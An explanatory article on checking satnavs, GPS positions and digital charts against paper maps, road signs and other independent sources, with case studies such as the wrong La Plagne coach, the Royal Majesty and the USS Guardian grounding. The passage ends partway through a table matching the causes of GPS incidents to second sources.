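# Checking navigation systems against a paper map or another independent source

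## What is being checked, and against what?

Navigation automation is any system that works out a position, a route or the next instruction for a person, such as a car's satnav, the autopilot of a ship or aircraft, or an AI chatbot asked for directions. These systems are usually right but sometimes badly wrong. A person who also has a paper map, a view of the road signs or some knowledge of the area can notice an error, but only by comparing that source with what the system shows.

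In a fairly ordinary example from March 2015, a coach left Leuven with a party of Belgians bound for La Plagne, a ski resort in the French Alps. The driver found three entries of that name in his GPS unit and picked the wrong one, so the coach headed for a village near the Spanish border, some 600 km from the resort, as BBC News reported in *GPS fail on bus sends Belgian tourists on 1,200km detour*. The Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, *Best-laid Plagnes of skiers in France can go badly wrong*, gave the distance as 700 km and quoted a bus official who said that they had not had the postal code. One passenger woke at first light and saw vineyards. He and the others had trouble convincing the driver that he was on his way to Spain, and it took a map of France to persuade him. The coach turned back at Toulouse and reached the Alps 24 hours late.

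Nobody reported a fault in the equipment. The unit gave good directions to the place the driver had selected, but a glance at a map before he left would have shown him that the place was far from the Alps.

### Position, map data and route

A navigation screen combines a position, map data, and a route with instructions in one picture. Different organisations produce these by different methods, and each can be wrong while the other two are right.

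The position usually comes from satellites. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its location and the exact time, and the receiver turns the delay of the signal into a distance. Three distances would be enough to fix a point if the receiver's clock were perfect, but a clock error of a millionth of a second shifts each distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore needs a fourth satellite so that it can solve for its clock error together with latitude, longitude and altitude. The result is only a set of coordinates. The US government's page *Help with Address, Route, and Map Problems in GPS Devices and Apps* explains that "GPS only gives you the blue dot".

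Under open sky, a phone's dot is typically within 4.9 metres of its true position, according to another government page, *GPS Accuracy*. Buildings and trees block signals, and walls reflect them, which lengthens their path and shifts the dot. Interference can cause far worse problems. Jamming is radio noise strong enough to drown out the satellites' signals, and losing satellites often produces an obvious symptom. One ship at Yanbu, in Saudi Arabia, reported a continuous alarm about too few satellites in April 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *GPS User Issue Detection & Evaluation (GUIDE) Tool*, a public log of unverified reports from users. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine, and it can leave the display looking normal. The Los Angeles Times article *Israel’s ‘GPS spoofing’ tricks missiles, but also commercial airplanes, dating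 apps* (2024) described phone users across the region whose apps placed them at Beirut's airport or in Cairo.

Map data are the stored roads, addresses, place names, coastlines and depths on which the software draws that dot. Private companies supply these data for phones and cars; the satellites transmit none of them. A common fault is that the data are out of date. Fortune (2024) reported that after steps were added to Greenside Lane in Edinburgh, drivers who followed their satnavs down it got stuck. A map provider may need weeks or months to verify and issue a correction, according to *How to Report a Mapping Problem Affecting GPS Devices, Apps, and Maps*, and most owners of dedicated devices, such as built-in car systems, do not download updates regularly.

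Some map data were wrong from the start. A 2011 US government explainer, *How to Fix Map Errors on Navigation Devices*, gives the example of a house at 150 Main Street. Without a plot-by-plot map, the software may assume that number 150 is halfway up the block. If a large property next door takes up two thirds of the block, the delivery truck stops in the wrong place. A record can also give the wrong location altogether. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google Maps Glitch Sends Tourists to the Wrong Norwegian Town* recounts how a Canadian rancher began to receive hundreds of visitors after a mapping glitch gave his address as that of a popular hiking trail. In all these cases, the device can still show the user's own position correctly.

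The software treats the roads as a network, assigns each stretch a number (usually the expected minutes) and searches for the chain of stretches with the lowest total from the current position to the destination. It then turns the chain into instructions and gives each one as the position nears the junction. Any error in the position or the map data can make the route wrong. The route can also be wrong when both are right, most simply because the destination is wrong. VRT NWS reported in *Belgian football fans’ coach travels to the wrong Wales* that a coach of fans on the way to Cardiff went to the village of Wales, in Yorkshire, after the driver typed "Wales" into his GPS. A chatbot's written directions are also a route, and they sometimes come without a map that would show such a mistake.

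The other weak point is how the system scores routes, which may leave out the road surface or the tide. On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that was a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, and an Arizona sheriff warned about the app again in the summer of 2026, according to Pujol's *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (2026). An Amazon van bound for Foulness Island, off the Essex coast, followed a GPS route onto the Broomway, a six-mile path across tidal mudflats that should only be walked with a guide, according to AccuWeather's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats*.

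Drivers can find it hard to tell which layer of a navigation system is at fault. Kast and Oldani (2026), in *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*, reported a complaint from Michigan that could have either of two causes. The map may contain a road that does not exist, or the routing may treat a private drive as a public one, and the driver sees the same arrow in both cases.

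### The second sources

To test any of this, a traveller needs an independent source, meaning information about position or route that does not depend on the same sensor, data or assumptions as the system being checked. Most people have access to several.

| Second source | What the person compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paper map or chart | The region, direction and roads of the whole route | Route and map data; position only with the help of something observed outside |
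| Compass | The actual heading against the direction of the destination | Route; position too, through dead reckoning |
| Road signs | Place names, road numbers, closures and restrictions | Route and map data; position where a sign names the place |
| Landmarks | The hill, church or coastline in view against what the display puts nearby | Position and map data |
| Radio fix | A position from bearings or distances to transmitters on the ground | Position |
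| Depth sounding | The measured depth against the charted depth at the displayed position | Position and chart data together |
| A passenger | What the passenger sees, and where the passenger meant to go | Route, above all the destination |
| Memory of the area | The roads as they were on the last visit | Map data and route |

Dead reckoning, in the compass row, means estimating position from a known start, using speed, heading and elapsed time. A ship that has steered due east at 12 knots for two hours should be about 24 nautical miles east of where it started, depending on the current. The estimate becomes less accurate over time, but with a magnetic compass, a clock and a log that measures speed through the water, it doesn't use satellites after the starting point.

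A paper map tests a route much more directly than a position, because it doesn't show where the traveller is. It can show at once that a route ends in the wrong part of the country. To check the position the system gives, the traveller also needs an observation to compare with the map, such as a street name, a church tower or a depth. Sometimes the observation is enough without the map. Ynet's *You are still in Israel, this is not Beirut* reports that navigation apps placed people in Beirut while they were looking at Tel Aviv, so they can't have needed a map to spot the mistake. The Christian Science Monitor reports that some passengers on a coach bound for the French city of Lille sensed early on that they were off course, and road signs giving the distance to Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, made them sure. The driver had chosen a small town called Lille in Belgium, 100 miles from the French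 city.

A mismatch does not always show which layer is at fault. If the chart gives 60 metres at the displayed position and the echo sounder reads 15, either the ship is somewhere else or the chart is wrong, and one sounding is not enough to tell which.

Having many instruments also does not guarantee independence. On 18 April 2026 the American merchant ship Maj. Richard Winters reported spoofing in the Baltic to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center. Two GPS receivers, a satellite compass, the satellite communication sets and the AIS (the transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and position) were all affected by the same spoofing, which put the ship at various places to the east, including on land near Kaliningrad. This is a common-cause error, a single fault that makes two sources wrong in the same way, so that they still agree. An officer who compared the two GPS receivers would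 have found no discrepancy.

A driver's memory can also be wrong in the same way as the satnav. One of the drivers who got stuck in Edinburgh said he remembered coming down Greenside Lane in the past, Fortune reported. His memory and his satnav agreed because both dated from before the steps were built. A paper map of the same age would have agreed with them too. However, Route Fifty's *Why paper maps still matter in the digital age* points out that a paper map usually has its publication date printed on it, and few drivers could say when their car's map was last updated. A printout from the app is not a second source for the roads it shows.

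### Terms for checking and for failing to check

A cross-check is a deliberate comparison of the system's output with an independent source, so discovering an error by waking up among vineyards does not count. The coach driver could have cross-checked by finding his chosen La Plagne on a map of France before he left Leuven. Every cross-check takes time, effort and attention. Reading a road sign that is already in view takes about a second, but a driver alone in a lorry has to stop before unfolding a map, and an officer taking bearings on the shore has less attention for the traffic ahead.

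Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace one's own search for information. For example, a driver with a satnav can type in the name of an unfamiliar town and accept the first entry without finding out where the town is, which they would have to do if they had no satnav.

A commission error is following an automated system's instructions even though other available information shows they are wrong. SlashGear's *Stranded Trucker Shows Why You Should Never Blindly Trust Your GPS* describes a truck driver in Sierra County, California, who one Christmas Eve followed GPS directions past several signs telling drivers to turn around and got stuck in deep snow. The better-known case of Sabine Moreau, a 67-year-old Belgian, is a less clear example. The Register's *Satnav blunder sends Belgian granny 1,450km to Croatia* (2013) reports that she meant to drive 80 km to Brussels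 but ended up in Croatia after 1,450 km, having seen road signs in French, then German and finally Croatian. She said she was distracted, so she may have barely noticed the signs rather than chosen to trust the satnav over them.

An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not announce it. Suppose that a truck satnav normally warns of low bridges. Its driver may stop reading the height signs, and then hit the one bridge that is missing from the database. Here the satnav has given no false warning or wrong turn for the driver to question. (The standard example at sea is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995.)

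Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so rare checking alone does not prove complacency. On a daily commute, where a wrong turn adds five minutes, one look at the route may be enough. A ship's officer who checks no more often in the Gulf of Gdansk than on the open ocean is harder to excuse. When the crew of the Maj. Richard Winters reported spoofing there on 12 April 2026, they noted that a Swedish notice to mariners already listed the area.

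### Backup and cross-check

The same paper map can serve as a backup once the navigation system has failed, or as a cross-check while the system still seems to work. Route Fifty notes that ambulances and fire trucks can keep a road atlas in the front seat as a backup.

A backup is useful only if somebody notices that the main system has failed. Near Bay City, Wisconsin, in April 2026, a boater was mapping a waterway when the signal dropped and the depth contours stopped appearing on the screen. The boater tried all four GPS units on board, then a phone, and the failure was obvious. A spoofed position or a route to the wrong La Plagne causes no such interruption, so nobody thinks to check the atlas.

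The same method can serve as a cross-check and then as a backup within a single watch. On 20 May 2026 a vessel in the Gulf of Oman told the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center that it had observed spoofing and was navigating by dead reckoning and manual fixes on the nearest shore. These methods were by then its backup, because somebody on board must already have realised that the GPS position was false. A shore fix taken while the display still looks normal is one way to find that out. On the Belgian coach, the map of France served as a cross-check, since the GPS unit was still giving directions when the passengers produced the map, but the coach had already driven through the night.

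## Why does a second source reveal errors that the system cannot show by itself?

In 2006 the Sanga Na Langa, a 13.5-metre passenger and fishing boat, was passing offshore rocks near Waiheke Island, New Zealand. The skipper knew the rocks, and his GPS display showed them some distance to starboard. According to Johnson, Shea and Holloway's *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, he was about to look at a paper chart when a lookout saw broken water ahead. About ten seconds later the hull and propeller ground over a rock. The next day the skipper noticed that the GPS showed his boat on top of a small island, although it was clearly not there.

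A navigation display can look right when its data is wrong, because every part of the picture comes from that same data. The software plots the ship's coordinates on a stored chart and uses both to calculate the distance to the rocks and the time of arrival. If the coordinates or the charted rocks are half a mile out, the distance is wrong too, but it still matches the positions on the display. Car satnavs usually go further and move the dot onto the nearest road, which hides small position errors.

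A navigation system can catch some of its own errors. Its software can raise an alarm when the receiver has too few satellites, a ship seems to be moving at the speed of an airliner, or a route has a gap. These checks compare data inside the system with other data inside it, or with a limit that a programmer set in advance. They could not have caught the error on the coach to the wrong La Plagne, because the GPS unit held no information about where the passengers had booked their skiing. Only information from outside the system's own data could have revealed the mistake.

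### What agreement is worth

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a satnav gives a wrong instruction on 1% of decisions, and a paper map (or the driver's reading of it) is wrong on 5%. Suppose too that the errors are independent, meaning that a satnav error makes a map error neither more nor less likely, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten.

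Over a million decisions, the satnav is wrong 10,000 times. The map is right on 9,500 of those, so a driver who compares the two sees a mismatch. Both are wrong on the other 500, but they lead to the same wrong turn on only 50, so the comparison misses only those 50 errors. The two sources also agree on the 940,500 decisions where both are right (99% × 95% of a million), which makes 940,550 agreements in all. The chance that the instruction is wrong when the sources agree is therefore 50 ÷ 940,550, or about 1 in 19,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a driver who uses the satnav alone.

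The map in this example makes five times as many errors as the satnav, but checking against it still greatly reduces the number of undetected errors because the map goes wrong on different occasions. Even a map that was wrong 10% of the time would let through only 100 errors in a million decisions. The drawback is a large number of false alarms. With the 5% map, the sources disagree on 59,450 decisions, and the satnav is right on 49,500 of them, so deciding which source to follow is a separate problem.

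The one-in-ten figure depends on the kind of decision. At a fork with two branches, two sources that are both wrong must give the same answer, so the comparison would miss all 500 joint errors. Two unrelated errors in a ship's position would almost never put it at the same false spot.

Now suppose the driver compares the sources on only a fifth of the decisions, chosen at random. The satnav is wrong on 8,000 of the 800,000 decisions that the driver does not compare, and another 10 errors go unnoticed among those the driver does compare. In total, 8,010 decisions in a million, or about 0.8%, are wrong and unnoticed, against 1% with no map. A perfect map would hardly help, since it would remove only the 10. Choosing better which decisions to compare would help more. If the fifth that the driver compares includes half of the satnav's errors, for example because errors tend to occur at complicated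 junctions and the driver checks those, about 5,000 go unnoticed.

Finally, suppose that the map shares 30% of the satnav's errors, perhaps because both are based on the same old survey. Of the 10,000 satnav errors, 3,000 also appear on the map, so the two sources agree on them. The remaining 7,000 add 35 undetected errors, at the same rate as before. About 0.3% of decisions are then wrong and unnoticed even if the driver compares every one, and both sources are wrong about once in every 310 times they agree. Closer attention cannot catch these errors, because they produce no mismatch.

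| How the driver uses the map | Wrong and unnoticed, per million decisions |
|---|---|
| Never compares | 10,000 |
| Compares every decision, independent errors | 50 |
| Compares one decision in five, independent errors | 8,010 |
| Compares every decision, 30% of satnav errors shared | 3,035 |
| Compares one decision in five, 30% of satnav errors shared | 8,607 |

These numbers are illustrative and real rates will differ, but the calculation separates two weaknesses that need different remedies. A driver who rarely compares the satnav with the map needs a reason or a reminder to do it more often. If the map shares the satnav's errors, the driver needs a different map.

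### Why a third source is needed to find the fault

As with the echo sounder and the chart, a mismatch does not show which source is wrong, but in some systems it is enough to know that one of them is wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, describes the slat and flap controls on the Airbus A310. Two programs ran on separate microprocessors, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay. The crew could then continue the flight and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red.

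Both designs relied on a safe state that did not require anyone to know which program had failed. Similarly, a ship in open water with room to stop can do so when two sources give conflicting positions, but a pilot short of fuel has to choose a course even without knowing which position is right.

When two sources disagree, a third can show which one is wrong. If a GPS position disagrees with a radar fix, and a depth sounding agrees with the radar fix, the GPS position is probably wrong. Engineers build the same check into equipment as a two-out-of-three vote. The vote is reliable only if no more than one source is faulty, or if two faulty sources don't fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

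### How a GPS receiver checks itself

Aviation GPS receivers apply this reasoning to the satellites in a procedure called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Each signal gives the receiver one equation:

measured distance = true distance to the satellite + error caused by the receiver's clock

Four satellites give four equations for four unknowns (latitude, longitude, altitude and the receiver's clock error), and these normally have an exact solution. If one satellite's clock drifts and makes the measured distance 500 metres too long, the receiver still finds a solution, but the position is wrong and there is no leftover discrepancy to reveal the error.

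With a fifth satellite, there are more equations than unknowns. The receiver finds the position that best fits all five distances, then calculates the residuals, the differences between the measured distances and those implied by that position. Ordinary noise leaves small residuals. If the combined size of the residuals exceeds a threshold, the receiver warns the pilot that the signals are inconsistent.

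With five satellites, the receiver still cannot identify the bad one. It could leave out each in turn, but the remaining four would normally fit exactly, whether or not one was bad. With six, leaving one out leaves five, which is enough for a test. If one signal is false, the other five will fit together, while any group of five that includes it should show a discrepancy. The receiver can then exclude the bad signal and carry on.

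A similar thing happens with points that are supposed to lie on a straight line. A line will go through any two points, even if one is misplaced. A third point off the line shows that something is wrong, but any of the three could be the misplaced one. With four points, the misplaced one can be identified because only removing it leaves three in a line. A straight line has two unknowns and a GPS solution has four, so GPS needs four satellites to calculate a position, five to detect an error and six to identify the faulty satellite.

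The test has limits even without interference. It works best when only one satellite is faulty, and the satellites must be well spread across the sky, because a large position error can produce only small residuals when they are poorly arranged. Many aircraft installations can also use altitude from the barometric altimeter in place of one satellite. The altimeter measures air pressure, so it adds a little information from outside the satellite system.

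Spoofing can defeat the consistency test. An attacker who wants an aircraft's receiver to show a false position can calculate the signal delays that would occur there and transmit a matching signal for every satellite in view. Once the receiver accepts these signals, all the equations fit the false position and the residuals are as small as usual. Adding a seventh or eighth false signal makes no difference, as long as the attacker has calculated it for the same position.

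If a cruder attack replaces only some of the signals, the receiver may detect that the false and genuine ones are inconsistent. But if most of the signals are false and fit each other, the receiver can reject the genuine ones.

RAIM compares satellite signals with one another, so it can only catch faults that affect some of them but not others. When spoofing made the Maj. Richard Winters appear to be on land, anyone on the bridge who could see water all around had evidence against that position that the satellite signals did not contain.

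### Second sources that share the fault

Plotting a position by hand on a paper chart checks the electronic display only if the position comes from a different source. The master of the cruise ship Royal Majesty required his officers to keep plotting positions by hand. In 1995 the ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite signals about half an hour after leaving port, because of a fault in the antenna assembly, and the equipment switched to dead reckoning without correcting for wind and current. As Johnson and colleagues explain, the officers took the positions for their plots from the GPS because it was the most convenient source. The plots therefore matched the display, as did the map overlaid on the radar, while the ship drifted about 17 miles off its track.

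Johnson and colleagues call the ship's redundancy little more than "skin deep". The bridge had plenty of equipment, including a receiver for Loran-C, a system that worked out position from the timing of radio signals sent from land. Plotting a Loran-C position on the same paper chart would have provided an independent check, because Loran-C did not rely on the broken antenna connection. But each officer assumed that colleagues were consulting different sources, and so felt justified in using only the GPS.

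The ship's own records contained at least one discrepancy. The logs showed a speed of 12.7 knots, but the officers had written different speeds by hand in the bridge log. Unlike the handwritten positions, the handwritten speeds were independent.

Two navigation apps can share the same errors if they get their road data from one supplier, even if they look different and choose routes differently. If the supplier does not know that Greenside Lane has steps, both apps will send a driver down them. The apps will also share any position error if they run on the same phone. Similarly, printing a map that an AI system drew does not make the map independent of that system.

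The second app may still help with other errors. A driver who enters the destination again from the booking confirmation has another chance to choose the right La Plagne, even if both apps use the same road data. Whether a source is independent therefore depends on the fault. Plotting GPS positions on a paper chart can reveal that the electronic chart has a reef in the wrong place, but not that the GPS position is false.

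Before relying on agreement between two sources, it is useful to ask what single fault would make both wrong. On the Royal Majesty, a loose antenna cable made both the navigation system and the hand-plotted fixes wrong. Two apps may both be wrong because of one outdated file. The question is harder to answer when two organisations have worked separately, because their sources may have no part in common.

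### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson published an experiment on that harder case in 1986. They tested the assumption of independent failures behind N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system takes the majority answer. If the programs do fail independently, the chance that several fail on the same input is tiny, by the same arithmetic as for the satnav and the map.

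Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves. Each got 15 sets of input data with the correct answers for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, which were different for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

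The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new random tests. They compared the results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had checked on several million cases. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of the 241 values it produced for a test differed from the 28th program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, by a margin so wide that a stricter level would have given the same result.

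In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by more than one program appeared at both universities, so sharing a classroom does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed 71 of the million tests, and two Irvine programs failed the same 71.

The researchers also looked at the code. A programmer can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they make is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

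People who worked separately made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson suggest that the mistakes may also have overlapped because ordinary testing removes random slips but leaves shared misunderstandings.

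A second version could still be useful in the experiment, because when one program failed, another chosen at random would have been right roughly 98% of the time. From the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. Some pairs did worse than this average, such as the Virginia program and either of its two companions from Irvine. Programs that failed on the same test did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers might have caught some of the joint failures too.

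The numbers may not apply to other systems, because the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson pointed out, however, that the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. They limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested, and said that several versions might still give the required reliability if engineers allowed for coincident errors. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

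*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. The failure rate required on a ship's bridge is less extreme, but a long record of agreement between two sources is still only weak evidence that they are independent, because sources that share their faults will also agree.

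Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, which used to be the main obstacle. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Researchers still have to measure whether these versions fail independently. The same uncertainty applies when a traveller asks two chatbots for directions and gets the same answer.

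A remote reef is difficult to survey, so several charts may rely on the only available source for it.

### USS Guardian

At 2:20 a.m. on 17 January 2013, USS Guardian, a US Navy minesweeper on her way from the Philippines to Indonesia, ran onto the Tubbataha Reef in the Sulu Sea. The grounding destroyed the ship. She was navigating with digital charts from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies them to most Navy ships. According to WTKR's *Digital chart error may have led to USS Guardian running aground* (2013), ships use the "general" and "coastal" versions of these charts in open areas such as the Sulu Sea, and more detailed versions in and around harbours.

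Two of these charts disagreed about the reef's position. Military Times' *Minesweeper's loss was preventable* (2013), an account of the Navy's investigation report, says that the ship's planned track ran straight into the reef on the general chart but passed a few miles clear of it on the coastal chart, which covers a smaller area in more detail. The coastal chart placed the reef eight miles from its real position, and the ship struck it almost exactly where the general chart showed the track crossing it.

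The captain, Lieutenant Commander Mark Rice, knew about the discrepancy during voyage planning. He chose the coastal chart and later told investigators that "it is well known that general charts are inaccurate". The rules required him and his navigation team to assess the difference between the charts, but they did not try to.

He had a reason to trust coastal charts in general, because they include detail that a chart of a whole region leaves out, but he had no evidence about this reef. The size of the discrepancy should have made him hesitate. Even on a chart at 1:1,000,000, eight nautical miles takes up about 15 millimetres, far more than the thickness of a line or a slight rounding of a coastline.

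The ship relied exclusively on GPS, according to the investigation's findings as reported by GMA News, but the error that mattered was in the chart. More GPS receivers would not have helped, because accurate receivers would all have put the ship in the same place on the same faulty chart. Johnson and colleagues recount that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had warned in 2002 about this kind of mistake. Surveyors had made many charts from less accurate positions than GPS provides, and some mariners were now willing to pass closer to charted hazards because they trusted their receivers.

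The error in the coastal chart came from an attempt to correct earlier errors. Before 2008, charts of the area included reefs and islands that did not exist. When asked to remove them, NGA updated the charts from commercial satellite imagery, which an agency spokeswoman told Breaking Defense (2013) was the only source available for that area. One image had the wrong location, so the reef was misplaced in the digital chart. In a later presentation on the accident, NGA gave a "faulty commercial source image" as the cause.

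In 2011 the agency obtained survey data that showed the mistake. According to Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy Minesweeper* (2013), the agency's director, Letitia Long, wrote to the Navy that staff had then corrected one portion of the digital chart but missed another. The spokeswoman said that three charts had contained the error, and that staff had updated two but overlooked the coastal one.

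These accounts suggest that the general chart was one of the two. If so, the general and coastal charts shared the error before 2011, and a captain who compared them in 2010 would have been falsely reassured by their agreement. Comparing them became useful only after the incomplete correction made them differ. In 2013 the comparison did expose the mistake, but nobody followed it up.

Several people could have made the comparison or acted on it. The agency had both charts and the 2011 survey, so its staff could have found the mismatch on shore. On the ship, Rice and his navigator, Lieutenant Daniel Tyler, had planned the track. Most of the sailors on watch that night did not know that the charts disagreed. The captain's written orders for the night also did not mention that the ship would pass within four miles of land, where the crew had to set a "navigation detail" to plot the ship's position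 more precisely.

A 20-year-old seaman came closest to changing the outcome. About two hours before the grounding, he told the officer of the deck (the officer in charge of the watch) that the electronic chart system was warning of a restricted zone. He recommended leaving the zone and setting the navigation detail. The officer called Tyler, who was asleep in his cabin, and Tyler decided that no detail was necessary. The officer said he had passed on the distance to the reef and the seaman's recommendation, but Tyler recalled neither. The detail would have put more people at the plot, but they might still have missed the error if they had only plotted more GPS positions on the coastal chart without checking them against something outside the ship.

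The lighthouse on the reef's south islet gave them that chance. At about 1:30 a.m. the radar picked up a contact off the bow, where there also seemed to be a white light. The ship's combat information centre reported a small vessel that was barely moving, and the officer of the deck turned to starboard to avoid what he took for a fishing boat. Lookouts then saw that the light flashed every five seconds, like a navigation light, and asked him about it. He expected the lighthouse to be off the port beam, directly to the left of the ship. Over the next 50 minutes, as the ship approached the light, he gradually came to think it was the lighthouse, but he did not stop immediately or call the captain.

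The lighthouse could have served as a third source, since its light does not depend on any chart. Using its bearing and a radar distance, the watch could have worked out where the lighthouse stood relative to the ship, and so which of the two charts had the reef in the right place. Even without seeing the general chart, they could have suspected the coastal chart because the light was in the wrong direction. Military Times reports that the crew also failed to make the required report of unexpectedly sighting a navigation aid, which might have alerted the captain in time.

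The exact sequence of events on the bridge is less certain than the chart error. The crew lost logs when they abandoned ship, and they destroyed some of the electronic chart records in an emergency procedure. Investigators had to rely on what people remembered many days later, and two crew members declined to be interviewed.

The investigation called the accident "wholly preventable" despite the bad chart, according to findings reprinted in USNI News' *Document* (2013). It identified a chain of errors rather than a single point of failure, and dealing properly with any one of those errors would have prevented the grounding. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded the U.S. Pacific Fleet, said a lack of leadership led the watch team to disregard the electronic warnings and what they could see. He also criticised the team for ultimately relying on charts that turned out to be inaccurate.

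KPBS's *Clues Emerge As To Why USS Guardian Ran Aground* (2013) reports that on 18 January, the day after the grounding, the Navy told its ships to be cautious with similar electronic charts and to compare them with paper ones. The advice was sound for this reef because the paper charts, according to NGA, had its position right. If NGA had printed them from the coastal file, both charts would have shown the same gap of clear water.

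## Which navigation errors would a paper map catch?

A correct paper chart would have exposed the error that destroyed USS Guardian, because the ship's digital chart showed the reef eight miles from its true position. Errors in road navigation are often much smaller. A driver can get into serious trouble because a system has the wrong height for a bridge or the wrong surface for a lane, and many paper maps don't show these details.

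### 158 incidents in the news

The most detailed evidence about what goes wrong on the road comes from *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017), a study of news reports of 158 "catastrophic incidents" involving satnavs and map apps. In the paper, the term covers anything from a fatal crash to a very long detour.

The researchers contacted police departments and national agencies in the United States and Germany, but none had a list of such incidents. They therefore turned to news reports, which public health researchers have used to study rare events such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars. They searched the LexisNexis news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards, refining their keywords after each attempt, and found 408 relevant articles. Many were opinion columns or repeat reports of the same event, and removing those left 158 stories, one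 for each incident.

Two members of the team, both trained in geography and computer science, classified the incidents by seriousness, type, technological cause and several other features. They first coded the same 40 articles to check whether they agreed. Their agreement on technological cause was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

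The stories described 52 deaths, including those of two children, in 44 incidents (the paper's text says 45). Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries, 52 led to property damage, legal trouble or similar harm, and 39 were mainly a great inconvenience.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash involving a single vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
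| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour, for example to a wrong address | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespass | 5 |

Of the crashes that Lin and colleagues found, 57% involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of US police reports. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42% of their crashes and less than 2% of the US sample. Many of these vehicles hit something because the road was too narrow or the overhead clearance too low for them.

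The collection cannot show how often satnavs go wrong, because nobody knows what share of such incidents reaches the newspapers. Journalists are more likely to report a death than a scraped bumper, so fatal incidents may be overrepresented. But when a driver dies alone, there may be no one to say that a satnav was involved. Almost all the articles (97%) came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand or Australia, and all are now about ten years old or more.

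The collection also omits errors that someone caught in time. If a driver looked at an atlas, saw that the satnav was heading for the wrong town and retyped the address, the mistake did not make the news.

The researchers also recorded whether drivers were local, but could not tell in 37% of incidents. Of the rest, 78% involved people from outside the area. The share across all incidents could be between about 49% and 86%, depending on who the unclassified drivers were. Many of the drivers in the collection therefore had no local knowledge to check the satnav against. One who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". These figures do not show how much riskier an unfamiliar area is, because people probably use satnavs more when they are away from home.

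### Matching the causes to second sources

The coders recorded a technological cause for 120 of the 158 incidents. For the others, the news story usually gave too little detail. Sixty-four of the 120 involved missing or incorrect attributes, meaning facts about a road other than where it runs. The last eight rows of the table below break down those 64.

The counts are from Lin and colleagues. The four columns on the right are this report's judgement, based on what each source normally shows, of whether it could have exposed the error, and some entries are open to argument. "Road atlas" here means a book of maps at about 1:200,000, where a kilometre takes up 5 millimetres. A topographic map, with contour lines and tracks, is typically at 1:25,000 or 1:50,000. At 1:25,000, a kilometre takes up 4 centimetres.

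| Technological cause | Incidents | Road atlas | Topographic map | Road sign | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or other object missing or wrong | 5 | Sometimes | Usually | Seldom | Yes |
| Wrong coordinates for a name or address | 7 | Only large errors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Wrong place with a similar name | 8 | Yes | Seldom | Yes, on the way | Yes |
| Confusing instructions or display | 18 | No | No | Usually | Usually |
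| Wrong or unexplained route preference | 18 | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |
| Road surface, width or other physical feature | 30 | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |
| Clearance height | 17 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic rule, such as no left turn | 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary blockage | 3 | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| National or other political border | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
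| Private area | 2 | No | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
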